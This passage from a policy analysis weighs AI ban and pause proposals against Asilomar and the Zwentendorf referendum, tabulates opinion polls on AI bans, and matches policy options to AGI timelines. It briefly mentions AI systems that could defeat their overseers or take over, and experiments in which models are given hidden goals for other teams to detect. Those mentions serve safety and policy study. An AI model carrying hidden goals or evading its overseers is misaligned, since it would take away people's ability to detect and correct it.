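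Biologists once ended a halt of this kind. In July 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might cause new diseases. Laboratories largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and other experts met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the danger of each experiment. Regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

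Asilomar suggests that scientists can agree on conditions for going ahead without agreeing on the exact risk. The biologists there could also start with weak organisms that would probably die outside the laboratory. AI researchers can likewise start with weaker models, but they disagree about whether the results would hold for a system able to defeat its overseers. A workable definition of consensus would therefore have to specify which experiments count as evidence. For example, it might require independent teams to plant hidden goals in many models, and other teams to find them reliably, before anyone votes on the next level of capability.

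### What would count as public consent

In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on a dangerous technology, asking whether to start its first nuclear power station, which was already complete at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. The result was legally clear, but it hardly showed "strong" agreement either way. Requiring 60% in favour in two votes some years apart would come closer to the Statement's wording. The United States has no national referendums, so Congress would have to decide on the public's behalf there. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would share the risk.

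Opinion polls are the only evidence so far, and most polls on bans come from organisations with a position on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign for prohibition, and the AI Policy Institute favours stronger regulation. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which commissioned a Gallup survey, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. YouGov ran its own poll on the 2023 pause letter, and the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question in wording it considered more neutral.

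| Sponsor | Date and sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, over 20,000 US adults | Six-month pause on some AI development, in several wordings | 58–61% support |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | The same pause, worded more neutrally | 51% support |
| AI Policy Institute | September 2023, 1,118 US adults | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
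| ControlAI | January 2025, 2,344 British adults | Make developers prove that AI is safe before release | 87% support |
| ControlAI | The same people | Outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% support |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | April–May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% agree |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% agree |

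The two pause polls, taken within weeks of each other, show how much the wording of a question matters. Support was seven to ten points lower with the neutral wording. Sampling error in a poll of 2,444 people is about two points, though the two pollsters also recruited people differently. In ControlAI's British poll, support for requiring proof of safety was 27 points higher than support for outlawing smarter-than-human AI among the same people. A campaigner could cite the support for proof of safety as backing for strict control, while an opponent could cite the gap as doubt about a ban.

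The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want a conditional ban, because they would accept superintelligence once it was safe, with people who want a permanent ban because they would never accept it. The 64% is therefore not the level of support for either ban alone. None of these questions covered whether people would still support a ban if China refused to join or if the ban delayed new medicines.

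The polls consistently show that most people in both countries prefer caution to speed. That is enough to justify a legislator in proposing a speed limit or a conditional ban. It doesn't show whether the public would tolerate a long ban once it required sacrifices, or whether they would agree to go ahead with development, which is the consent the Statement requires.

### Matching the options to arrival dates

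The fast, middle and slow views of when AGI will arrive also favour different options. On the fast view, there is a 50% chance that somebody builds AGI before a new president could sign an American ban, so people who hold this view need a measure that can start now. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, wants an immediate pause until alignment and security are much better. The best argument for waiting periods is that companies can adopt them without a law, though they gain only months.

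On the middle view, a ban has time to take effect, and the terms for ending it matter most. Without a halt, AGI would have an 83% chance of appearing in the 20 years from 2029. On the slow view, that chance is only about 36%, so a 20-year halt starting in 2029 would probably end before anyone could have built the banned systems. Legislators with that much time could prepare inspections and conditions now and let their successors, who will know more, decide how long the ban should last.

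The table assumes that the main AI powers take part in each measure. If China does not take part, even the strictest American ban might achieve little more than a speed limit would.

| Option | Who could end it | AGI around 2028 | AGI around 2032 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban (Sanders–Casar) | Congress and the president | Probably too late unless Trump signs it | Stops the work, but gives up the benefits too | Commits people early to a choice that can wait |
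| Conditional ban (the 2025 Statement) | Scientists and the public, by a method nobody has defined | Suitable only as an emergency measure | Best fit, if the law defines both conditions | Useful to prepare, with little to forbid yet |
| 20-year halt (*A Narrow Path*) | Nobody early; it expires or governments renew it | Probably too late | Covers the likely dates, at a high cost in lives if the risk is low | Would probably expire too soon |
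| Waiting periods (Amodei) | The companies now, an agency under his proposed law | Can start at once but gains only months | Useful while governments negotiate, too weak alone | Cheap, and probably enough for now |
| Movable ceiling (OpenAI) | Not specified | Needs a number and an enforcer within months | Workable with independent tests | Leaves time to find a better measure than perplexity |
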